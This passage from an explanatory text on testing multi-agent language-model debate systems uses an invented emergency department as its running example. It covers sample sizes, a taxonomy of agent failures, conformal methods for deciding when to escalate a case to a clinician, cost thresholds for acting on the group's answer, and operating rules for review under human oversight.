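Nearly all the extra missed admissions were among older patients. The bias measure is the difference between the two groups' rates. It rose from 0.8 points before debate (12.5% against 11.7%) to 26.7 points after (40.0% against 13.3%). Small groups make this measure imprecise, and the 95% interval for the gap after debate runs from about 9 to 44 points. A department that compares ten groups and reports the largest gap will find a sizeable one by chance, so it should name the groups in advance and include more patients from the small ones.

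### How many cases a test needs

Suppose debate spoils 6% of answers and repairs 4%, a net loss of two points. For each patient the change is −1, +1 or 0, and its variance is

$$s + r - (s-r)^2 = 0.06 + 0.04 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference. It just excludes zero when

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 957.$$

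About 950 patients are therefore enough if the test shows exactly 6% and 4%. But about half the time, chance will make the observed loss smaller than the true one, and the interval will then include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the department has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number to about 1,950. If the vote and the debate were tested on different patients, and each was right about 80% of the time, the department would need about 6,300 patients for each method.

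Many published tests of debate are small. For a single accuracy score, Bertalanič and Fortuna put the largest margin of error at 3.0 percentage points with 1,017 questions and 9.8 with 100. They argue that 100 questions are enough to detect large effects, which is fair, but a test of that size can't reliably detect a two-point loss in accuracy. Running one patient's case through the debate five times shows how stable the answer is, but it still adds only one case to the sample.

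Severe errors are rare, so measuring their rate takes even more cases. If a test of 300 patients finds none, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a test of 300 would find none about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} = 0.049$). In general, if a test of $n$ cases finds no severe errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a severe error.

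The calculation understates the possible error rate if few of the patients could suffer the error. If one patient in ten needs admission, 300 patients include only 30 whom the system could wrongly send home. Even if it misses none of those 30, its true miss rate could be almost 10%. A department can add more patients who needed admission to the test, then weight the results to match its usual mix of patients. Without the weighting, overall accuracy would not reflect the patients the department actually sees.

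### Controls that isolate the discussion

To find out why answers changed, the department can run the two controls that Bertalanič and Fortuna used, in which agents either revise their answers alone or read messages about unrelated problems. If revising alone took the invented system from 85.0% to 87.5%, reading other agents' answers would account for only half a point of its gain. The department should run the same control for missed admissions. If missed admissions also double when agents revise alone, changing the group of agents will not solve the problem.

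Messages about other patients are hard to make irrelevant, since they might still prompt an agent to check for something like sepsis. The hidden-profile experiment described earlier had a similar problem. Its four candidates had the same names in every case, so a message about the wrong case still mentioned possible answers to the right one. The control also used 48% more tokens than the real debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore treats the difference between the two as descriptive, not as proof of what the messages did.

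The last control removes one agent. The department keeps the other agents' first answers, reruns the discussion without that agent, and compares the results. Removing one of three agents leaves two, which may tie, so it is better to replace it with another copy of a remaining model. The difference then shows what the removed model added beyond being a third participant. This control can also identify the agent causing a bias. If an agent that rarely changes its answer, like GPT-4.1 in the moral disputes, persuades the others to send older patients home, replacing it should reduce missed admissions.

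### Local and recent cases

If benchmark questions were in a model's training data, the agents may recall answers that they appear to work out. That inflates scores, and it may also distort the debate if agents defend recalled answers more firmly. Bertalanič and Fortuna used mathematics problems with unusual numbers, which make recall harder. They shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions so that a shared bias toward option C would not look like conformity. They also discarded 183 of 1,200 mathematics problems because the official answers did not give a definite whole number.

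Such precautions make a benchmark cleaner, but not more like one department's patients. The main test should use consecutive local cases from after the models' training data ends, with the gaps and copying errors that real records contain. It should be run on the finished system. Holding back some cases that nobody uses to adjust the system would let the department retest it after a change.

The correct diagnosis may not be known yet in recent cases. Testing the system only on patients with a firm diagnosis would leave out those nobody investigated, who are the patients a poor system is likely to miss. A patient who went home and never returned may have recovered or gone to another hospital, so the department has to follow up all patients, whether or not they have a firm diagnosis. The clinicians who determine the outcomes should not see what the agents said.

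### Labelling failures with MAST

A developer cannot tell what to repair from a count of wrong answers. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a list of failures called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces (full records of what agents wrote and did), averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They sorted the failures they found into 14 types under three headings.

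- **System design**, such as repeating finished steps (15.7% of the failures later labelled) or not recognising when to stop (12.4%).
- **Misalignment between agents**, such as acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) or withholding information (0.85%).
- **Verification**, such as stopping too early (6.2%), checking too little (8.2%) or checking wrongly (9.1%).

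Three experts then labelled 15 traces separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each batch. Their agreement in the final rounds was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which they agreed and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On systems and tasks that had played no part in building the list, it was 0.79.

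Reading traces is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 of them. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Most failures are absent from most traces, so chance alone would give about 74% agreement, as calculated from those two figures. Of the failures the model reported, 83% had also been labelled by the experts, but it found only 77% of the failures the experts had labelled. It would therefore be unwise to assume a debate had no failures because the model reported none.

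MAST has led to two useful repairs in ChatDev, a simulated software company. One agent was ending conversations without the agreement of the agent that played the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check that the work met the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6%.

The main limitation of MAST, Cemri and colleagues' list of failure types, is that it was not drawn from debate systems. Most of the seven systems they studied divide up work such as programming, and in none do agents debate by answering the same question and revising over several rounds. No type in the list directly covers conformity or wrong consensus. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to fit such failures into MAST. Critics who suppressed a correct minority fitted under communication between agents, but a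 group that drifted to a midpoint between its members' views had no clear place. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found further gaps when agents hold private information, for instance when no agent discovers what another can do. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they warn that an automatic labeller may confuse types with similar symptoms.

A failure's label also doesn't identify its cause. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses MAST to describe the mix of failures remaining in a system, and explicitly not to blame particular steps. People find it hard to identify which agent or step is to blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers working separately reached an agreement of 0.72 on which agent had caused a failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a fourth annotator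 reviewed three colleagues' labels for 536 failures, and all three had fully supported the final label in only 35% of cases.

Even a correctly labelled error may not have affected the outcome. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 traces, more than half of them from the MAST collection, and found at least one local error in 75.2% of failed runs and 54.3% of successful ones. If a system fails half the time, finding a local error in a run raises the probability that the run failed from 50% to only 58%. An auditor who reads only failed runs would find errors in most of them and might assume that each one caused the failure.

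A better test is to correct the error and let the agents continue from that point. Huang and colleagues did this for seven combinations of system and task, and also continued the runs from the same point without the correction. In one combination, 47.2% of failed runs succeeded with the correction and 1.0% without it. In another, 42.1% succeeded without the correction, and adding it brought no clear improvement. A debate developer could test a harmful flip by restoring the agent's correct answer and replaying the later rounds, but would also need to replay them without that change for comparison.

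### Scoring the discussion itself

A framework from Virginia Tech is closer to debate. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, designed it for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a city should ban building on the coast. Each agent states its position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model rates the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. Let $x_a^t$ be the position of agent $a$ in round $t$ and $q_a^t$ the rating, with $A$ agents and $T$ rounds, where the first answers count as round one. Engagement is the average change of position, weighted by the quality of the reasons:

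$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)} \sum_{a=1}^{A} \sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\left|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\right|$$

If one of three agents moves from 2 to 0 in a single exchange, with reasons rated 0.8, and the other two don't move, engagement is 0.8 × 2 / 3 = 0.53. Responsiveness measures how often agents move towards the others' average position, also weighted by the quality of the reasons.

Influence asymmetry shows whether one agent dominates. It credits an agent each time another moves towards its earlier position, and turns the credits into shares $p_a$ that add up to 1:

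$$\text{asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}$$

Equal shares of influence give 0, and a single agent with all the influence gives 1. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 0.18. The last measure, balance, penalises a group that reaches most of its agreement in one round or swings between agreement and disagreement. Two further outcome scores show whether any agent would prefer to change its final position and whether the agents are more satisfied than at the start.

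Pitre and colleagues checked the measures by instructing agents to misbehave. Each measure fell most under the fault it was meant to detect. Engagement, for example, fell by 81% when agents refused to change position. The researchers also had people read pairs of debates on city planning or politics and choose the one with the better discussion. The combined measures matched the readers' choices in 70 to 75% of pairs, depending on the topic and model. A language model acting as judge matched them in 56 to 63%, and consensus was little better than chance. But the readers had been instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so the comparison favored the measures.

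The evidence on correct answers comes from 100 difficult exam questions. The combined measures correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the first majority was wrong, 74% of high-scoring debates reached the right answer, compared with 40% of low-scoring ones. Part of that gap follows from how the measures are defined, because changes of position raise engagement, and a group that starts with a wrong majority can seldom recover unless somebody changes position.

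A more serious problem for high-stakes use is that, in the multiple-choice version, responsiveness rises when an agent switches to an answer that more of the others hold, which is also what a conforming agent does. Only the rating of the agent's reasons distinguishes responsiveness from conformity, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may earn a good rating. When agents followed instructions to agree without evidence, responsiveness fell by only 31%. The two outcome scores are worse at detecting conformity, because a unanimous wrong answer is perfectly stable and increases the agents' agreement. Low asymmetry is not always desirable either. If the only agent that has read the scan persuades everyone else, the discussion has worked. Pitre and colleagues gave each agent a distinct contribution partly for this reason.

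Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so a developer should not simply maximise them. Pitre and colleagues state that the scores do not guarantee that an outcome is correct, unbiased or safe, and call for expert review and human oversight in high-stakes use. The models they tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Qwen model, are no longer current.

The emergency department can judge whether either tool is worth using by counting the severe errors it catches for a given number of reviews. A very simple baseline is to review every patient on whom the agents' first answers disagreed. In the invented test, those answers were split on 300 patients, including 21 of the debate's 24 missed admissions. After the debate, answers were still split on only 50 patients, including two of the 24. To improve on the baseline, a process measure would have to find more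 than 21 missed admissions in 300 reviews, or 21 in fewer reviews.

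## Deciding when to act on the group's answer

A test on past cases measures how often a debate system is wrong, but it does not determine whether the system should act on its answer to the next case. The system can act on the group's answer or escalate the case to a person. Many debate systems never escalate. They end the debate when the agents agree, then act on the answer.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on 4,158 exam questions from eight subjects, with ten options per question. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B each answered once and revised three times. Their first answers differed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these debates (23.9%) ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer. So did 117 debates that began in agreement. In total, 586 debates ended in wrong consensus and 3,434 in correct consensus.

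A unanimous final answer was right 85.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the group's preferred answer across all questions (about 84.1%), so final agreement should hardly change anyone's confidence in the answer. Agreement before the discussion was more informative, since only 5.3% of debates that began with matching answers ended in a wrong consensus.

Even agreement between models that have never communicated is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) choose the better of two replies. The average correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors was 0.206. For $n$ judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is

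$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5.$$

Better models still shared many of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated between accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

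### From stated probabilities to a decision

Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC propose Conformal Social Choice, a method that a developer can add to an existing debate without retraining any model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

First, each agent states a probability for every option. A program then averages these probabilities, giving each agent the same weight. To decide how high an option's average must be, the developer runs the same debate on $n$ calibration cases, whose correct answers are known. Each calibration case gets a score,

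$$s_i = 1 - P(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $P(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the average probability that the agents gave to the correct answer. A high score means that they thought the truth unlikely. Let $\alpha$ be the share of sets that may miss the right answer. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat q$. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha$ = 5%, that is the 95th score.

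In a new case, an option stays in the set if its average probability is at least $1 - \hat q$. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the case and the list. If none remain, a person reviews the case from the beginning.

Suppose the 95th score is 0.7, so that the threshold is 0.3, and three agents state these probabilities:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
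|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Agent 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

All three agents prefer A, so a system that acts on agreement would return A. But here both A and B clear the threshold, so a person decides between them. If the averages had been 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, this system would have acted on A.

Thresholds can be far lower than 0.3. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold after the last round was 0.26 in mathematics, 0.008 in health and 0.003 in law. On the health and law questions that the agents got wrong, they often gave the correct answer almost no probability, so the threshold has to be very low to keep that answer in the set often enough. A health question could therefore go to a person because a second option had an average probability of 1%. The final sets contained about four of the ten options in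 health and seven in law.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal Social Choice comes with a guarantee about its sets. Let $C_t(X)$ be the set for a new case $X$ after round $t$, and $Y$ the correct answer. If the developer fixes $t$ in advance, and the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable (roughly, they come from the same source and their order carries no information), then

$$\Pr[\,Y \in C_t(X)\,] \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

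With 99 calibration cases and one new case, there are 100 scores, and the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the correct answer meets the threshold for inclusion in the set. This holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are inaccurate, although poor probabilities produce larger sets.

In the main experiments, 93.0% to 97.6% of sets contained the right answer, against a target of 95%. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with Amazon's Nova Pro, the figure for physics was 90.5% to 92.6%, depending on the round. That is roughly two to four standard errors below the target, a bigger gap than a random split of the questions would usually produce, and they don't explain it.

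The guarantee applies to all the sets together, including those that go to a person, but it is easy to misread as a limit on errors in automatic decisions. Suppose the system escalates 60 of 100 cases, each with the right answer in its set, and acts on the other 40, getting five wrong. The sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, as guaranteed, but one in eight automatic decisions is wrong.

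A guarantee that 95% of answer sets will contain the right answer does not protect a particular patient or group of patients. If the sets contain the right answer for 98% of 900 younger patients and 68% of 100 older ones, the overall rate is still 95%. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that no method can guarantee the same rate for every kind of case without assumptions about the data, unless it returns every option.

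A developer can set separate thresholds for a few groups chosen in advance. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that limits the error rate among the questions a model answers. With one threshold for all groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. With thresholds for nested groups, it never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for two small models on science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

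The guarantee also weakens if new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, for instance when a hospital starts receiving patients from another region. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This method needs a sample of the new cases but not their correct answers.

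To save computation, Wang and colleagues also tried ending each debate at the first round that left a single option, but every round is another chance for a wrong option to be the only one left. If the sets miss the right answer 5% of the time in each of four rounds, and the misses fall on different questions, the right answer will be missing in some round for 20% of questions. Setting $\alpha$ to 1.25% per round would restore a 95% guarantee across all four rounds. But at $\alpha$ = 1%, the final sets in health contained nearly nine of the ten options, which is little help to a reviewer.

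Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for early stopping. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) calibrates the stopping rule and the final set together, but for a single line of reasoning rather than a debate. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) comes closer, since the user sets a limit on wrong actions before a multi-agent discussion begins. The stopping rule in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) is instead meant to save computation. It relies on a score for how closely the agents agree, which can be high even when they share a mistake.

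### How many wrong agreements it caught

At the last round, with $\alpha$ = 5%, the set contained more than one option in 480 of the 586 cases of wrong consensus (81.9%). A system that acted at that point would have escalated those 480 cases, along with 31.9% of the cases of correct consensus (about 1,100).

The first two columns of figures below give these rates for each subject. The last two describe the version that stops early, and its accuracy excludes questions it first resolved in the final round.

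| Subject | Wrong consensus flagged (%) | Correct consensus flagged (%) | Decided automatically (%) | Accuracy of automatic decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5 | 95.9 | 6.2 | 90.0 |
| Health | 88.1 | 69.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Engineering | 88.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 95.5 |
| Psychology | 91.2 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 94.7 |
| Economics | 62.0 | 26.5 | 73.9 | 93.9 |
| Chemistry | 82.5 | 18.8 | 78.8 | 96.8 |
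| Physics | 70.7 | 8.4 | 87.2 | 95.7 |
| Mathematics | 11.4 | 0.6 | 98.2 | 94.6 |

In health, the method flagged 59 of 67 wrong agreements, but also 232 of 335 correct ones. One in five flagged agreements was wrong, compared with one in six of all agreements, so the flag hardly helps a reviewer find the errors. The method is more useful for showing which agreements are likely to be correct, since only eight (7%) of the 111 it did not flag were wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, it missed 31 of 35 wrong agreements because the agents' confidence in their wrong answers was so high.

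The 81.9% is not the share of errors that the early-stopping version would prevent, because that version may already have acted on some of these questions in an earlier round. Its automatic decisions were still more accurate than those of a system that stops at agreement. In law, the difference was 22.1 points (90.0% against 67.9%), though the 90.0% rests on only about 30 questions. Wang and colleagues describe this as a selection effect, because the agents reasoned no better but the system declined to act on most of the questions they found hard.

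Discussion did not always make the reviewer's task easier. The average set of options shrank from 2.1 to 1.3 in physics between the first and last answers, but grew from 3.7 to 4.1 in health.

### Simpler rules

Wang and colleagues compared their method with rules for acting or escalating based only on the averaged probabilities. Under one rule, the system acts if the leading option's probability is at least 0.95. Two others use thresholds tuned on the calibration cases, one for the leading option's probability and one for entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options.

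| Rule at the last round | Wrong consensus flagged (%) | Correct consensus flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Social Choice | 81.9 | 31.9 |
| Leading option at least 0.95 | 79.4 | 26.8 |
| Leading option, tuned threshold | 79.7 | 33.5 |
| Entropy, tuned threshold | 80.0 | 35.1 |

The differences are small, and the rule that needs no calibration sends the fewest correct answers to a person. Wang and colleagues did not test the previous section's baseline, which was to review every case where the first answers differed. Their counts imply that it would have caught 469 of the 586 wrong agreements (80.0%). It would also have escalated between 39% and 44% of the correct ones, which is worse than the other rules, but it needs no stated probabilities and can be applied before any discussion.

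Conformal Social Choice adds the guarantee and the list of remaining options. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses may find the list useful. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient, a list with both answers means only that the system could not rule either one out.

### Weighing an error against a review

None of these rules says how much certainty is enough. That depends on what an error would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the group's answer is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c_\ell$ the cost of a human review. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$, so the system should act only if

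$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_\ell, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when the probabilities are accurate. The rule treats the reviewer as always right, though reviewers make mistakes. Estimating the cost of a review is the easier part. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly pay. In an emergency department, the cost should also include any harm from the wait.

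If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the system should act without review only when the chance of error is below 2%. The automatic decisions in the table above had error rates from 3.2% in chemistry to 10% in law. At that cost ratio, acting on one of these decisions costs on average as much as 1.6 reviews in chemistry and five in law, so reviewing every case would be cheaper. Automation would be cheaper only if an error cost less than about 31 reviews in chemistry, or ten in law.

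These are averages, so some of the automatic decisions may have been safe enough, and a stricter target can identify them. With $\alpha$ = 1%, the first answers alone left a single option on 46% of the mathematics questions, and 99.7% of those options were right, which meets the 2% limit. Under the same target, only ten of the 409 health questions and none of the law questions ever reached a single option. All ten health answers were right, but ten cases are too few to establish an error rate below 2%.

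If agents are told how serious an error would be and left to decide when to escalate, their caution may depend heavily on which model is used. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this approach with eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model was told how accurate its information was, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick tended to act only above about 92%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted how cautious it would be.

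When the prompt stated that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 63.9% of cases, up from 62.0% without the statement. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with the statement and more reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked calculations of this trade-off made Qwen nearly perfect, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. When the prompt omitted it, the model's output included a made-up figure, and its choice was right about 84% of the time.

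Nobody knows the exact accuracy for each new case, and the models' own estimates were too high in 66% of the comparisons. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by three points and applies a 98% threshold will act when its true accuracy is only 95%. If an error is 50 times as bad as a review, the expected loss from acting is then equal to 2.5 reviews. It is safer to measure error rates on past cases and have ordinary software apply the rule.

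### Limiting the error rate of automatic decisions

The cost rule calls for a limit on errors among the answers the system acts on, which the guarantee for Conformal Social Choice does not provide. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a method that does. It works with any score of uncertainty, such as the entropy of a group's averaged probabilities. The developer lists possible thresholds in advance and counts, for each one, the calibration cases it would accept ($n$) and the errors among them ($k$). One way to find an upper bound $B$ on the true error rate is to solve

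$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} B^j (1-B)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. The method picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping $B$ within the limit. If no threshold does, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

With a limit of 2% and $\delta$ = 5%, a single threshold needs 149 accepted cases with no errors. A developer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances of being misled, so the proof divides $\delta$ by 20, which raises the number to 297. The paper's algorithm omits this division and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so a developer who copies it will not get the guarantee that Dong and Shinnou prove. The bound is again an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so each group that needs protection must have its own bound.

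The emergency department from the previous section can apply this to its invented test. Suppose an unnecessary admission is as bad as five reviews, and a missed admission is 20 times worse, equal to 100 reviews. The department should then act on advice to admit only if the chance of error is below 20%, and on advice to discharge only if it is below 1%. The debate recommended admission for 172 patients, 96 of them wrongly (56%), and discharge for 828, 24 of them wrongly (2.9%). Both error rates are above the limits, so the department should not act on either kind of advice without a review.

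Discharges look safer among the 700 patients on whom the agents' first answers agreed. The debate recommended at least 528 discharges in this group, and three were wrong, an observed error rate of at most 0.6%. But the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1.5%, so the department can't yet act on these discharges automatically. At the same observed rate, it would need about three times as many discharges to bring the bound below 1%.

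## Running a debate system under human oversight

In the invented emergency department, a clinician still has to see every recommendation. How many errors the clinician can catch depends partly on how the department runs the debate and what records it keeps. The operating rules below are in the order they apply to a case, from the agents' first answers to the clinician's review. Some have experimental support, and others are sensible but untested.

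### Record the first answers before any exchange

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 computer programs were correct. The models first judged separately, then debated for three rounds. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, but the vote was split on 16 of them, which was a warning sign of error. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and the vote was unanimous on all of them.

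Debate also made an outside check useless. Shu replaced one judge's vote on each program with the result of running a fifth of that program's tests, which can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three. This corrected two verdicts before the debate but changed none after one round. A hospital with an outside check, such as a drug-interaction database, should therefore apply it to the models' first answers, before they debate.

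When judges reconsidered their answers without any peer messages, this produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so the system should save their answers before any revision. The 291 programs were also easier than the rest. Among the 277 that dropped out after one round because of an unreadable reply, 31% had started with a four-to-three vote, compared with 4% of those that remained. One judge was involved in most of these failures, but an unreadable reply is easy to detect and is still a reason to send a case to a person.

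### Debate only when the first answers differ

In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that stops if a Llama and a Qwen model give the same first answer. Otherwise the two models debate, and if they still disagree, a larger group votes. On the MMLU exam questions, the system stopped at once in 80.1% of cases, and 92.2% of those answers were right. Answers that the pair agreed on only after debating were right 64.3% of the time, so a reviewer needs to know whether the models agreed before or after debating.

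In a thousand such questions, the system would make roughly 137 errors. In about 63 of these, the models would agree on a wrong answer and stop, so nearly half of the errors would never reach a debate. But debating them may not have helped. When Liu and colleagues made the models debate every question, accuracy was 86.36% instead of 86.30%, and token use doubled. Debate either left the shared mistakes in place or made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed.

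Different models share many mistakes, as the previous section showed, and discussion can entrench them. *M3MAD-Bench* examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions.

In the emergency department, the rule would skip debate for 700 of the 1,000 patients and leave 40 unanimous errors uncorrected. Reviewing a random tenth of those 700 patients would find about four of the errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Catching the rest would require wider review or evidence from outside the group.

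Other systems start a debate when a single agent seems unsure, so they don't need a second opinion to decide whether to debate. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses the first agent's confidence, usually measured by the average probability of the words it wrote. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025), the agent argues against its own answer, and a small classifier then checks 41 features of the text for signs of hesitation. The table compares selective debate with debating every question. The figures for Eo and colleagues are averages across five models.

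| Study and test | Debate on every question (% correct) | Selective debate (% correct) | Cost of selective debate, compared with debating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: exam questions (MMLU) | 86.4 | 86.3 | 50% of tokens |
| Liu and colleagues: graduate science (GPQA) | 51.5 | 54.0 | 66% of tokens |
| Eo and colleagues: reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 53.3 | 54.7 | 24% of model calls |
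| Eo and colleagues: several steps (StrategyQA) | 76.0 | 76.1 | 38% of model calls |
| Fan and colleagues: medical exam (MedQA) | 81.9 | 82.0 | 32% of tokens |
| Fan and colleagues: exam questions (MMLU) | 89.5 | 89.2 | 30% of tokens |

Selective debate consistently saves many model calls, but its gains in accuracy are less certain. Eo and colleagues report an average of 1.02 calls per question for Llama-3.3-70B on the story questions. A debate takes six calls, so only about three of the 756 questions can have been debated. Yet the reported score is 1.5 points higher than the single agent's, which is about 11 more correct answers. Most of that gain must have come from something other than debate, perhaps a different first prompt. Selective debate also scored lower than full debate on StrategyQA with two of the five models.

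A trigger can also skip a needed debate. On the medical exam, full debate would have corrected the single agent's answer on 11.9% of questions, and the classifier skipped two fifths of those debates. On another 4.9% of questions, it skipped debates that would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so average accuracy hardly changed. A hospital would still have to check whether any of the uncorrected errors were severe.

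A model's confidence is a poor trigger for finding such errors. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence. Confidence may be better for identifying cases where debate would do harm. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) found that, in classifying how the parts of an argument relate, debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Where the first model was most certain, 62% of the changes made the prediction worse. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also uses word probabilities to trigger debate. For high-stakes use, disagreement between two different models is the safer trigger, since it does not depend on a model detecting its own mistake.

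### Keep the exchange short

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three agents that debated with groups whose members revised alone. The study used three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. After three rounds, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the models, and 0.5 points more accurate for the third, a difference that could be chance. Debating groups reached a wrong consensus 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than groups whose members revised alone.

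Longer debates mainly strengthened the agreement. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents revised alone. The three debating agents were then equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters. Liu and colleagues also found little benefit in longer debates. Increasing their limit from two rounds to six raised accuracy on MMLU from 86.0% to 86.3%, but lowered it on the harder science questions from 55.1% to 50.0%.

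One round of debate is a sensible default, mostly because further rounds cost money and add little. Stopping after one round does not protect dissent, though, since 93% of the rise in unanimity in Shu's experiment came in the first round. Reviewers therefore need the saved first answers to see where the agents disagreed.

### Require quotations and check them early

The reasons in a transcript may not explain how an agent reached its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answers, 49 to 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13 to 35% of agents that changed their answers when revising alone. Much of the reasoning written during a debate may therefore justify a choice the agent has already made.

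With the Qwen model, a peer's reasoning shifted an agent's preference about twice as far as the peer's answer alone, so an invented blood result could spread through a group. The system should require agents to quote the patient's file exactly for each factual claim, and a program should check that the quotation appears there before any other agent reads the message.

This timing is untested, and quotation checks seemed to add little to the score in the collaborative debates described earlier. They more clearly help the reviewer, who can go straight to the passage.

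### Keep the first vote and the dissent

If a debate breaks down, for example because of an unreadable reply or a false quotation, the system should use the vote it saved at the start. In the tests by Batra and colleagues, this would lower accuracy by about one point. In the emergency department, the first vote made fewer of the most serious errors, with 12 missed admissions compared with 24 after debate. The first vote still needs review, especially if it was split.

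A reviewer should also see every case in which the debate overturned the first vote. The invented test has 90 such patients, and the debate was wrong about 30 of them. Nobody appears to have tested this review rule, but any department that saves the first answers can test it on past cases.

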